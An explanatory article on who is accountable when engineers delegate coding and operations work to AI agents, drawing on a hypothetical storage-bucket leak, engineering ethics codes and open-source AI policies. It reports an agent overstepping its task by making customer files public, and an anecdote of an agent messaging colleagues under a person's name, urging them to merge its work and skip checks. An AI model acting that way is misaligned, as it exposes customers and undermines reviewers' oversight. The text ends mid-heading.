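# Who answers for an AI agent's work: accountability of engineers who delegate coding and operations

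## How delegated engineering work runs, and who takes part in it

Software engineers now hand whole tasks to AI agents. An engineer describes a bug, a new feature or a change to cloud infrastructure, and the agent reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests and returns a finished change. Sometimes that change breaks a service or exposes customers' data. Accountability for delegated work concerns who must then explain what happened and face the consequences. People assign the task, grant the agent's permissions and approve the change, even when the agent writes every line.

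A coding agent is an AI system that plans and makes changes to a codebase over many steps, with limited supervision. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines it as a large language model plus a "harness", the surrounding program that lets the model read files and run commands. Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are examples. Older AI tools completed the line a programmer was typing, whereas an agent can produce a whole change from a description of the task. The delegating engineer is the person who gives the agent its task and starts it.

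Delegation became ordinary within about a year. In September 2026, more than 40% of new pull requests (proposed code changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which cites GitHub's own *Octoverse* report (2026). GitHub sells a coding agent, so independent counts are a useful check. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched for traces that agents leave, such as configuration files and co-author lines, and found them in 72% of 12,794 projects that began after late August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. Many of the newer projects are themselves tools for AI coding, which probably raises the share. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026)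 used a stricter measure, counting only pull requests that name an agent as co-author, in a million repositories of critical open-source software. That share was much lower, but it rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

### One delegated change, from task to postmortem

The course of a delegated change is easiest to follow in an example. This one is hypothetical.

A company's customers upload documents to a storage bucket, a container for files that a cloud provider hosts. Uploads begin to fail with an "access denied" error because the upload service has lost its permission to write to the bucket. The delegating engineer assigns the bug to a coding agent with a one-line instruction to get uploads working again.

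Some tools can draft a plan at this point and wait for a person's approval. Ververs and colleagues found that one planning task early adopters of agents kept for themselves in 2025 had become joint work by the summer of 2026. In the example, nobody asks for a plan. The agent rewrites the bucket's access rules so that anyone on the internet can read and write files there. This makes uploads work, but restoring the missing permission would have been enough. The company keeps its cloud settings in text files alongside its code, so the new rule is only a few lines in a larger change that also tidies the upload code and adds tests.

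The agent opens a pull request so that others can review the change before it joins the main codebase. The automated tests pass, but while they check that a customer can upload a file, none checks that a stranger cannot download it.

A second engineer, the reviewer, reads the upload code fairly carefully, skims the settings file, sees that the tests have passed and approves. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking independently, makes this kind of skimming more likely. An approval is the recorded act that allows a pull request to merge. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation and contract terms of several coding agents, and they stress that this record shows only that a party with the authority to approve did so, not what that party understood. The approver does not have to be a person. GitHub's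 agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, but Cursor, another vendor, documents a product that can approve changes below a risk threshold the customer sets in advance.

Merging adds the change to the main codebase, and deployment puts it into production, the live systems that customers use. Monitoring software then tracks error rates and response times, which both improve because uploads work again. Eleven days later, at three in the morning, an alarm about unusual download traffic pages the on-call engineer, the person on the rota to respond when a live system fails. The engineer, who has never seen the change, takes an hour to trace the traffic to the bucket and close it to the public. By then, strangers have copied thousands of customers' files.

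The night-time page is the part of the story closest to fact. In *Prompt to Prod*, a talk about how the gaming company Roblox automates its software development, Swerdlow says engineers now wake at night to debug code they do not understand, and he calls this a real problem.

In the following week, the team writes a postmortem, a review of the failure. Many companies make postmortems blameless, which means they look for causes in the system and do not punish people for honest mistakes. The records the team examines list the agent as the author of the change, the delegating engineer as the person who assigned the task, and the reviewer as the person who approved it.

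### When the agent works on the live system

The pull request gave people at least one chance to stop the change. An ops agent, an AI system that inspects or changes running systems to deploy, configure or repair them, can act without giving people that chance. If the company had asked an ops agent to clear the upload errors, an agent with sufficient permissions could have opened the bucket by sending a single command to the cloud provider. Nobody would have had a proposed change to read or approve, and the harm would have begun within seconds. Afterwards the team would have had to reconstruct events from the cloud provider's logs and the agent's session record, if the company had kept them.

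Those logs may also attribute actions to the wrong party, because an agent often runs with the permissions of the person who started it. Swerdlow describes a friend at a leading AI laboratory who left an agent working on a ticket overnight. The agent messaged the friend's colleagues under the friend's name, asking them to merge its pull request and assuring them they could skip the checks. Roblox tries to mark agents' actions so that they are distinguishable from a human's in an audit.

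In practice, coding and operations are merging. For some changes at Roblox, agents write the code, review it, deploy it and revert it if something goes wrong, with no human review at any stage. Swerdlow said this covers a small subset of production changes, mainly experiments on the homepage, where the company can limit a new version to a small group of users. Roblox also had to improve its tests and add automatic rollback first. Before the automation, launching such an experiment required a person to act at 18 points. Some of those steps were surely drudgery, but each gave someone a chance to notice a fault and gave the company someone to ask about it later.

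### The six parties

Six parties were involved in the storage-bucket leak or its repair, but three of them barely appear, if at all, in the record of the change.

| Party | Part in the example | What the party controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating engineer | Gave the agent a one-line task and started it | The wording of the task, and whether to ask for a plan |
| Reviewer | Skimmed the settings file and approved the change | Whether the change could merge |
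| On-call engineer | Answered the page and closed the bucket | The speed and manner of the repair |
| Platform team | Set permissions that allowed public buckets | Limits on what any change, human or AI, could do |
| Manager | Set the pace at which the team had to deliver | Deadlines, workloads and time for review |
| Tool vendor | Built and sold the agent | The agent's design, its default safeguards and the contract terms |

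A platform team runs the shared infrastructure that a company's other teams build on. In this case, the team had let the deployment system apply any bucket setting in the codebase. If the team had banned public buckets across the company, the agent's change would have failed at deployment, and at worst uploads would have stayed broken for another day.

The manager's influence is less direct. In the example, the manager had asked for more finished work each week without setting aside extra time to review it. Real managers face this pressure too. Swerdlow describes seeing one engineer complete many more planned items than a colleague at the same level, apparently because of AI, and says that how to reflect this in promotions is still an open question. There is good evidence that the extra output creates more work for reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026)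 used the different dates at which 718 firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects. Adopting agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, but reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and the firms did not complete significantly more work overall. An earlier study, *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and colleagues, 2026), found that individual code changes written with agents' help are larger than those people write alone. A manager who asks for more delegated changes is therefore also asking for more reviewing.

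### Accountability, task responsibility, cause and liability

People could call any of the six "responsible" for the leak, or at least for its aftermath, and mean something different each time. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a sea captain, which the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells. The captain always maintained that winter storms were responsible for the loss of the ship, but a criminal court held him responsible for negligence and a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart distinguished the duties that come with a role, causing an outcome, liability for it, and the mental capacity to control one's own conduct.

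Scholars of governance use "accountability" to describe a relationship. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as one between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum may be a single person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a court. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine or disciplinary action, or informal, such as a damaged reputation, and they can include rewards. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information.

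The postmortem meeting can serve as such a forum. The delegating engineer has to explain why the task was so loosely worded, and the reviewer has to explain why they only skimmed the settings file. The company is also an actor, since its customers will want an explanation and a regulator may want one too. Publishing a full log of the agent's actions would provide transparency but would not satisfy Bovens's definition. A log gives a forum material to work with, but it achieves little if nobody has to answer questions about it. Accountability in this sense comes after the event, but people who expect questions tend to prepare for them. This is a reason to decide before the work begins who will be the accountable owner, the person who must explain a change and act on its consequences after it ships.

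An agent cannot take the actor's place. It can generate an explanation on request, but it has no duty to give one, and a company that withdraws its permissions or replaces the underlying model is repairing a tool rather than punishing anyone. Developers seem to agree. In a survey that Ververs and colleagues ran in August and September 2026, with 242 usable responses, nearly everyone who answered the question held that developers must be accountable for an agent's mistakes. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and LinkedIn groups, and most respondents worked in Germany, so the result can't be generalized to the whole profession. The survey result also doesn't settle which developer should be accountable. The example has three candidates, and the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes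 the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

Being responsible for a task means doing the work. Many organisations record this in a RACI matrix, which lists who is responsible for each task, who is accountable, whom to consult and whom to inform. Ververs and colleagues applied the matrix to the writings of four prominent early adopters of coding agents. The agent was responsible for a few tasks and shared responsibility with a human for others, but it was never accountable. So the agent in the example can be responsible for writing the fix while an engineer remains accountable for it.

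Whether a person causally contributed to the leak is a question of fact, and it depends on whether the leak would have happened without their act or omission. A more precise task, a closer review or a company-wide block on public buckets would probably have prevented it. The manager's contribution is harder to establish, because nobody can know whether a slower week would have led to a more careful reading. The on-call engineer did not cause the leak and affected only how long it lasted. That engineer may still have to account for the repair, just as an accountable owner may have to explain a fault that somebody else introduced.

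Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and it may fall on a party whose actions were never examined in a postmortem. Customers whose files leaked would normally pursue the company they have a contract with, not the engineer who approved the change. The company might then turn to the vendor, but it might already have accepted the risk under the vendor's terms. Cursor's terms, as Farrag and Saber report, make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions and bearing the risks of using them. GitHub's terms of service require the user to review, test and validate output before use, although Farrag and Saber found no such express duty in the main documents that govern its enterprise customers. Background law may add duties that no contract mentions. Such terms divide the risk between vendor and customer, but they don't settle which of the customer's own people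 should have read the settings file.

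## What professional codes require of an engineer who delegates

Vendor contracts leave open which of the company's own people should have read the settings file. Professional codes come closer to an answer because they attach duties to particular acts, such as approving, testing and supervising. The most detailed one for software is the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, which a joint task force of the society and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) wrote in 1999. Its eighty clauses apply to anyone who claims to be a software engineer, including managers. They long predate coding agents, so applying them to the storage-bucket leak takes some interpretation.

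### The 1999 code and the storage-bucket leak

Under clause 1.01, engineers accept "full responsibility for their own work", but it isn't obvious that this includes a change made by an agent they delegated to. The more sensible reading treats the agent as a tool and its output as the work of whoever started it, which matches what nearly all the developers in Ververs and colleagues' survey thought. If "own" meant typed by hand, the change in the example would be nobody's work and the clause wouldn't cover it. The meaning of "own" makes little difference here, though, because the clauses that matter most to the leak cover approving, testing and correcting software, whoever or whatever wrote it.

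Under clause 1.03, engineers may not approve software without a "well-founded belief" in its safety. They also need good grounds for thinking that it does what its specifications require, has passed suitable tests and will not reduce anyone's privacy. The reviewer in the example sincerely believed that the change was safe, but based that belief on a careful reading of the upload code and a set of passing tests, neither of which covered who could read the bucket. Passing tests is only one of the clause's conditions, so a reviewer can't treat it as proof of the others.

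This clause is hard to apply to automatic approval. When a company lets a product approve every change below a set level of risk, nobody forms a belief about any particular change. The engineer who sets the level might still have good grounds for a belief about the whole class of changes. Roblox, for instance, can automatically reverse its unreviewed homepage experiments. It is hard to see what comparable grounds an engineer could have for changes to the rules on who can read customers' documents.

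Clause 3.10 requires the delegating engineer to ensure adequate testing, debugging and review of the software they work on. The agent's tests covered only uploads, which was inadequate for a change to access rules. Clause 3.08 requires well-documented specifications that satisfy users' requirements. The one-line instruction to get uploads working again was a poor specification because it didn't say that files must stay private, which every customer would have insisted on.

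Clause 4.02 allows engineers to endorse only documents that they supervised or that fall within their competence, and only if they agree with them. The reviewer did not supervise the agent, so the endorsement has to rest on competence. A reviewer who understood cloud permissions could properly have endorsed the change after reading all of it. One who knew only the upload code should have asked a colleague to check the settings, as clause 7.08 advises for matters outside an engineer's competence. Clause 4.02 fits code imperfectly, because it mentions only documents while the task force elsewhere writes of "software or related documents", but a file of cloud settings is about as close to a document as software gets.

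Once the leak has begun, clause 6.08 makes engineers responsible for detecting, correcting and reporting errors in software they work on, even errors somebody else introduced. The on-call engineer, who had never seen the change, met the duty to correct by closing the bucket. If the delegating engineer or the reviewer had noticed the public setting the next day and not reported it, that person would have breached the clause.

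The code also requires managers to have effective procedures for promoting quality and reducing risk (clause 5.01) and realistic estimates of schedules and staffing (clause 5.05). A manager who asks for more finished work without allowing time to review it probably falls short of both requirements. Clause 5.11 forbids managers to ask an engineer for anything inconsistent with the code, so telling an engineer to approve agents' changes unread would itself be a breach.

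The managers' clauses also protect engineers from unfair blame. Managers must inform engineers of standards before holding them to those standards (5.02) and provide due process when someone alleges a violation (5.10). If the company never told its reviewers to read settings files line by line, it would have a weak case for disciplining this reviewer under company policy, even though clause 1.03 called for more care than the reviewer took.

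### What the later computing codes add

The ACM's own, more recent code (ACM, 2018) covers harm and machine learning more fully. Under principle 1.2, people responsible for unintended harm must undo or mitigate it as far as possible, even if they caused it while carrying out an assigned duty, as restoring uploads was in the example. Principle 2.9 adds that engineers should take steps to notify people affected by a data breach promptly and clearly. Principle 3.4 applies to the platform team and the manager because it condemns processes that negligently violate the code or "tend to enable" others to violate it. A deployment system that applies any bucket setting it finds arguably fits that description.

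Principle 2.5 calls for "extraordinary care" in identifying and mitigating the risks of machine-learning systems. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, they must be reassessed frequently as the system evolves in use, or the system should not be deployed. This principle most naturally applies to the vendor that builds an agent. But a company that lets an agent change its infrastructure is also deploying a machine-learning system, and on that reading it should reassess the agent's risks whenever the vendor replaces the underlying model.

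BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, approved the eighth version of its code before coding agents were in common use (BCS, 2022). It has since planned a review. BCS's *Code of Conduct Working Group ToR* (2024) lists five benchmarks, including the Engineering Council's ethical principles and feedback from members, but none of them mentions AI.

For now, software engineers have to work out for themselves how the codes' general clauses apply to agents. Those clauses spread duties over several people. The reviewer should have read the settings file before approving it, and the delegating engineer should have had it properly tested. Unlike the rules for licensed engineers, the clauses don't make one person answerable for the whole change.

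### A ruling on two uses of AI

US states license professional engineers, who put their personal seal on plans they take responsibility for. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents them, has a Board of Ethical Review that applies the society's code to specific cases. Its Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, involves a licensed environmental engineer, "Engineer A", who had two jobs for one client. One was a report on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data from a site that Engineer A had observed for more than a year. The other was plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure.

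Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to check drafts had just retired. So Engineer A used AI for both the report and the plans. For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information and refined the prompts a few times to get a first draft. Engineer A then checked key facts against journal articles, searched the web for copied phrasing and made small edits. For the plans, Engineer A used an unfamiliar drafting tool, gave the result a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client found the report satisfactory, although it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

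The board held that the report had remained under Engineer A's "direction and control", because the engineer was competent in the subject and had checked the draft thoroughly. It still called this use of AI partly unethical, because Engineer A had put the client's private information into the tool without permission and had left out technical citations. The board reasoned that entering data into an "open-source" tool amounted to placing it in the public domain. That is doubtful as a general rule, since an engineer can run open-source software on a private machine. But the underlying duty to keep a client's information confidential unless the client consents does matter for an agent that sends code or customer records to an outside vendor.

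The board ruled that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans before sealing them, because Engineer A relied on the drafting tool's output without verifying it properly. It did not object to the tool itself. Decades earlier, in Case 90-6, it had accepted that engineers may seal documents made with computer-aided design software if they directed and controlled the work. In Case 98-3, it had condemned an engineer who bought a design CD-ROM and began offering construction services without any experience of them. The CD-ROM's advertisement had promised that even someone who had never designed a highway could do so by pointing and clicking. Engineer A, by contrast, had the relevant competence.

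The board compared using AI to giving an intern a problem to solve. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints at the start, challenge the recommendations, and accept the result only after understanding it. AI-generated work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny" as human work. Software teams already work this way with interns, giving them small tasks and reviewing their pull requests. A senior engineer who asked an intern to repair a bucket full of customers' documents would probably have mentioned that the bucket had to stay private, which the instructions for the storage-bucket task left out.

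The comparison has limits. The board itself points out that supervising an intern involves critical discussion, mentorship and professional development, which AI cannot replicate. A supervisor also learns over months which mistakes a particular intern tends to make. An engineer who starts using a new agent, or the same agent with a new model, has no such history, which is a reason to read "at least" as meaning more.

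The ruling is inconsistent on disclosure. In its discussion, the board reasons that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that this warranted disclosure under the clause on giving credit. In its formal conclusion, the board finds that Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to tell the client unless the contract required it, and only encourages engineers to consider doing so. The conclusion answers the question put to the board, so the ruling creates no duty to disclose. But the board considered only what a client should know. A colleague who is about to check the work has a stronger claim to be told, because knowing how it was made helps them decide where to look for mistakes.

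### Responsible charge and code review

Responsible charge is the standard an engineer must meet before sealing a design. NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards, defines it in its model law for the states as direct control and personal supervision of the work. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* (2017) elaborates that the engineer must be active in the work from conception to completion, and must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing a finished document, however carefully, does not qualify if the engineer had no part in developing it.

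One way to break this rule is "plan-stamping," NSPE's term for when a public agency makes most of the design decisions and then expects an outside engineer to seal the drawings. NSPE calls this unethical. An engineer who approves an agent's pull request just to keep the queue moving is doing much the same thing.

North Carolina has turned the standard into a set of tests. Eben explains in *Law*, an article for *North Carolina Construction News*, that until May 2024 a licensed engineer there could exercise responsible charge only over employees. The state's licensing board then extended responsible charge to subcontractors and other non-employees, and in return specified what the engineer must do. The table applies the tests to the two people who could have stopped the storage-bucket change before it merged.

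| What the engineer must do | Delegating engineer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Have and use authority to change or reject the work, both in progress and when finished | Could have redirected the agent at any point, but gave one instruction and waited | Saw only the finished change |
| Know the work's scope, needs, limits and special requirements | Knew the bucket held customers' documents, but set no limit on access | Skimmed the file that controlled access |
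| Be able to answer detailed questions about the decisions | Could not have explained why the bucket became public | Could not have explained it either |
| Accept full responsibility, and keep records that demonstrate it | Appears in the records only as the person who assigned the task | Appears in the records only as the person who approved the change |

Neither was in responsible charge of the change, but the delegating engineer could have been. That engineer could have stated that the files must stay private, asked for a plan, rejected the public access rule when it appeared in the plan, and read the finished change. None of this requires writing the code by hand. An ordinary code review starts when the work is finished, so even a reviewer who read every line and caught the mistake would not have been in responsible charge. A reviewer who sends a change back several times with instructions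 directs its development to some extent, but few would call that an ordinary review.

In Case 24-2, the board was satisfied with Engineer A's direction and control of the report, although most of the checking came after the AI had written the draft. This seems more lenient at first, but Engineer A had also gathered the source material, steered the draft through several prompts and spent more than a year observing the site. The board did not have to consider a design that someone else had commissioned from an AI tool and an engineer had then checked exhaustively. That would be the closest equivalent of a good code review, and it would fall short under NSPE's definition.

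If a software team adopted this standard, the delegating engineer would be accountable for an agent's change, and the review would be an additional check by someone else. The team would lose some speed, because an engineer who has to follow each piece of work from start to finish can't leave ten agents running overnight and approve the results in the morning. The standard may also suit bridges better than software, since a team can reverse a bad change to a website in minutes. That is a good reason to relax it for homepage experiments, but not for work that could let someone copy customers' files, which nobody could reverse.

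### Rules that mention AI by name

A year after its rule change, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors applied responsible charge to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Under the guidelines, licensees must directly control the work and oversee all the data that goes into the AI program. They must also be "capable of reproducing the output independently", without using AI. Licensees should not use AI on a project unless they are already competent to do the work, and should keep records of inputs, outputs and validation.

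The reproduction test is stricter than anything in the software codes. It presumably means that the engineer could reach an equivalent result unaided, since the same prompt often gives different code on different occasions and requiring identical text would make no sense. Any engineer who knows cloud permissions could have written the few lines that restored the upload service's access. Someone who had never worked with them would fail the test, and under these guidelines should not have delegated the task. Many engineers find agents useful because agents let them work in unfamiliar languages or systems, and the North Carolina approach would rule out much of that work.

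The requirement to oversee all inputs fits coding agents less well. The board seems to have had in mind an engineer who verifies data and then enters it into a program. A coding agent searches the codebase and chooses which files to read, perhaps hundreds in one task. An engineer can restrict what the agent can access and inspect a log afterwards, but verifying every input in advance would defeat the purpose of delegating.

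The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), a British professional body with members in many countries, takes a broader approach. Its code, revised in March 2026, includes the sentence "Accountability cannot be delegated to technologies such as artificial intelligence" in its guidance on integrity (ICE, 2026). Members must disclose how much they use AI. Those who interpret data from AI must understand its limitations and risks, and any use must be justified, proportionate to risk and in the public interest, with clear benefits over other methods. These provisions are in the guidance notes, not the rules, but the institution warns that acting contrary to the guidance is likely to breach a rule.

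ICE members therefore have a duty of disclosure, which NSPE's board declined to impose. The North Carolina guidelines require records but do not mention telling the client. The British code has no reproduction test. It instead requires supervisors to have enough expertise to oversee the work they are accountable for, and to pay particular attention to work that the people they supervise have done with AI. Supervisors should also accept responsibility for those people's work. By that standard, the manager in the storage-bucket example would also have to answer for the change if they supervised the delegating engineer.

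The sentence about delegating accountability rules out the agent as the accountable party but leaves open which human is accountable. US law has the same gap. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports that accountability generally falls on the people and organisations behind an agent, and that a California statute now prevents defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. A company that loses this defence still has to work out internally whose failure it was.

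Professional codes also apply more readily to individuals than to organisations. The surveyors' body RICS is a partial exception, because its standard on responsible use of AI, in effect since 9 March 2026, binds both regulated firms and members (Ward, 2026, *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*). A similar standard for software would let a professional body examine the company's decisions about bucket permissions and delivery targets, as well as the conduct of the engineers who worked under them.

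### How much force codes have in software

Most software engineers could reply that none of this binds them, because they do not need a licence. Attempts to create one have attracted little interest. Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998 (NSPE, 2018). NSPE, the IEEE Computer Society and two other bodies developed a dedicated exam, which was introduced in 2013. NCEES, which ran the exam, counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings and discontinued it after April 2019. NSPE (2023) maintains that anyone who designs, develops or oversees AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet licensing standards, but this is a policy position, not a law. Even in other branches of engineering, exemptions in state law let some engineers practise without a licence, and NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* recommends abolishing these exemptions.

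US courts have "almost universally rejected" software malpractice, the idea that programmers owe the special duties of care that doctors and lawyers do, according to Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*. Communications of the ACM's *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* reports that every court to consider the question has refused to treat software developers as professionals. In the leading case, *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), the judge found that software lacked several features of a profession, including licensing, extensive formal training and a system for disciplining members who violate a code of ethics.

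Engineers and their employers can still be sued. As the same article explains, people outside the recognised professions can face claims for ordinary negligence, in which a jury compares their conduct with that of a reasonable person. The jury can consider what is customary in the industry but may decide that the custom itself is careless. In malpractice cases, by contrast, jurors must judge conduct by the profession's own customs, not by their own view of what was reasonable. If the storage-bucket leak led to a negligence claim, the company could not defend itself simply by proving that reviewers everywhere skim settings files. Following a code of ethics would not be a defence either if the jury found the company's conduct unreasonable.

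The article argues that courts should recognise software as a profession anyway. It would treat a field as a profession if practitioners must exercise judgment, some bad outcomes are inevitable because of real uncertainty in the field, and society needs the work done regardless. It argues that software qualifies because even careful engineers ship undetected faults. Recognition would give codes legal weight, since a code that reflected and guided actual practice would help define the duty of care. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) extends this argument to the people who build AI models.

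Recognition might backfire for delegated work. Customs for supervising coding agents are only a year or two old, and teams under pressure are forming many of them. If courts deferred to custom now, they might protect the kind of skimming that let the bucket change through. The argument for recognition would be stronger once the profession had settled on a standard of supervision worth deferring to. Its codes could set that standard without waiting for the courts.

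Individual engineers sometimes face punishment. The blog post *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026) warns programmers that vendors and managers will deflect the blame for an agent's serious mistakes and that "You will be held accountable". It cites James Robert Liang, an engineer sentenced to prison for his part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The example supports less than the post suggests, because that scandal involved deliberate deception, whereas the reviewer in the storage-bucket case was careless at worst. The prediction that junior staff tend to be blamed is more plausible than the threat of prison.

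Professional bodies can also impose sanctions, though those for software engineers are mild. BCS can expel a member, and ACM may take "remedial action" when a member reports a breach of its code, but neither can stop anyone from writing software. A licensing board has much more power. North Carolina's board can restrict a licensee's area of practice, impose further education or require re-examination, according to NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026).

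A contract can make a code legally binding. A hospital buying software could require its supplier's engineers to meet clause 1.03 whenever they approve a change, and approving one without good grounds would then breach the contract. Under NSPE's ruling on disclosure, Engineer A would likewise have had a duty to tell the client about the AI if the contract had required it. Employers can also write a code's requirements into their own rules for using agents, and could then discipline engineers who break them, whether or not those engineers belong to a professional society.

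Codes may be most useful to an engineer who wants to refuse an instruction. Suppose a manager tells a reviewer to approve a backlog of forty agent-written changes by the end of the day. The reviewer can answer that clause 1.03 forbids approval without a well-founded belief that each change is safe, that clause 5.11 forbids the manager from asking for it, and that clause 5.12 forbids punishing anyone for raising the concern. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* quotes a young programmer who read ACM's 2018 code and said, "Now I know what to tell my boss". FindLaw, a legal information site, calls that code "merely advisory", and a manager who ignored the reviewer's objection would break no law. But if one of the forty changes later exposed customers' files, the refusal and the published standard behind it would be on record.

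## Writing an organisation's rules for agent use

An organisation's rules can bind engineers who aren't under a licensing board. They can also name the person who answers for an agent's change, which most professional codes don't do. The company in the storage-bucket example had no such rules. Whoever writes them has to decide whether engineers may use agents and whether they must disclose it. The writer also has to decide who may sign for a change, what that person must do before signing, which changes need a second or more senior person, and what happens when someone breaks the rules.

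Open-source projects have worked through these choices in public because they accept code from strangers, who need to be able to read the rules. An employer can keep its rules internal. Not all of the projects' rules suit a company. The maintainers who decide what to merge are often volunteers who can turn a contributor away but can't discipline one. A company pays its reviewers, knows its engineers and controls what its deployment system accepts.

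Written rules are uncommon even among popular projects. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched the 1,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub, where a star is roughly a user's bookmark, and found AI policies in 118. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use and 74% required human involvement. A larger follow-up, by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, covered 281 policies, 36 of which came from well-known projects and organisations that the researchers added by hand. Most such rules are very new. The follow-up also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 of which were created in 2026.

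### Whether to allow agents

In the follow-up survey, 83.3% of policies permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. The researchers see no shift towards restriction since their first survey, but the two are hard to compare because the first counted policies that discourage AI and the second counted only those that forbid it.

The share of projects that ban AI also depends on which projects researchers count. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, compared the original 118 policies with a list of 106 projects that open-source developers had compiled for a discussion of AI rules. On that list, 36% prohibited any use of AI. Robles and German also classed 69% of the original policies as allowing AI, while Hora and Robbes had counted 78%, so some policies are evidently ambiguous even to researchers.

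The programming language Zig has one of the clearest bans, a "Strict No LLM / No AI Policy" that covers prose as well as code. Immich, a photo-storage project, asks contributors not to submit pull requests generated with a language model, because such code tends to need a lot of back-and-forth, which wastes the maintainers' time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU among the projects that restrict or reject AI-generated code because of concerns about its origin, its quality or who will answer for it.

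A ban on agents is a short rule and spares reviewers many judgement calls. But it relies on engineers' honesty, because reviewers can't reliably identify agent-written code, and when an engineer uses an agent secretly, the reviewer knows less than they would under a disclosure rule. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes bans. A ban would have prevented the leak in the storage-bucket example, though a hurried engineer could have written the same public access rule by hand.

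A partial ban may suit a company better. Agents working on Empirical, a library for scientific software, may do simple maintenance, such as updating a version number, but may not write new source code for the core library. A company could similarly bar agents from writing new code in the files that control access to customers' data.

### The Linux kernel's rules, line by line

The Linux kernel has a short AI policy that its developers argued over for much of 2026. The policy grew out of a meeting of maintainers in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written consensus, promised to draft one but did not commit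 to enforcing it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires contributions made with AI to follow the standard development process and comply with the kernel's licence. It forbids AI agents to add "Signed-off-by" tags. A submitter adds this tag, with their name, at the end of a patch's description to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. According to the kernel's guide to the certificate, *Sign your work*, the signer confirms that they wrote the patch or have some other right to submit it as open source. The policy reserves sign-off for humans because only they can legally certify the certificate; an agent would face no penalty for a false certification.

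People who sign the certificate certify that they have the right to submit the code, but not that it works, that it is safe or even that they have read it. If the storage-bucket team had used sign-offs, the delegating engineer could have honestly signed the damaging change, because the company had the right to use all the code in it.

The certificate is awkward for agents even on its own subject, the origin of code. A language model sometimes repeats part of its training data almost word for word, which Hora and colleagues call "recitation", and the person submitting the result usually cannot tell. Under the kernel's policy, the human submitter bears this risk and must ensure that the contribution complies with the kernel's licence.

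The rest of the policy deals with quality. The submitter must review all AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". A full review would have included the settings file that opened the bucket. The policy still requires less than responsible charge, because the review can begin after the agent has finished.

A companion page, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, goes further. It tells contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit, and not to submit anything they can't. It suggests listing the tools and prompts used, the parts of the patch that a tool affected, and how the contributor tested the patch. The kernel's Technical Advisory Board wrote the guidelines in January 2026, and the commit message in the Linux kernel documentation's change history (2026) presents them as restating what the community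 had expected for years.

"Full responsibility" leaves unclear what a maintainer who accepts a bad patch has to answer for. Other projects are more explicit. Mastodon, a social network, makes the human contributor "the sole party responsible". The policy of uv, a tool for managing Python packages, holds contributors responsible for the code they publish and adds that "we are responsible for any code we merge and release". The uv policy is better for a company, because a reviewer who knows that someone else is solely responsible has less reason to check the change carefully.

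The kernel also has a procedure for the agent itself. An AI assistant that looks for bugs must try to reproduce any non-trivial bug before reporting it, write a fix, test the fix and state what it could not test. It must leave the result to a person and "never send anything itself". The agent that wrote under the name of Swerdlow's acquaintance, asking the acquaintance's colleagues to merge its work, would have broken that last rule.

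An agent can fail to follow a written instruction. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophy papers on AI agents for lessons that software teams could use. It advises pairing the instructions in an agent's configuration files with checks. The storage-bucket team, for example, would tell agents never to make a bucket public and also set the deployment system to refuse public buckets.

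### Whether to disclose an agent's part

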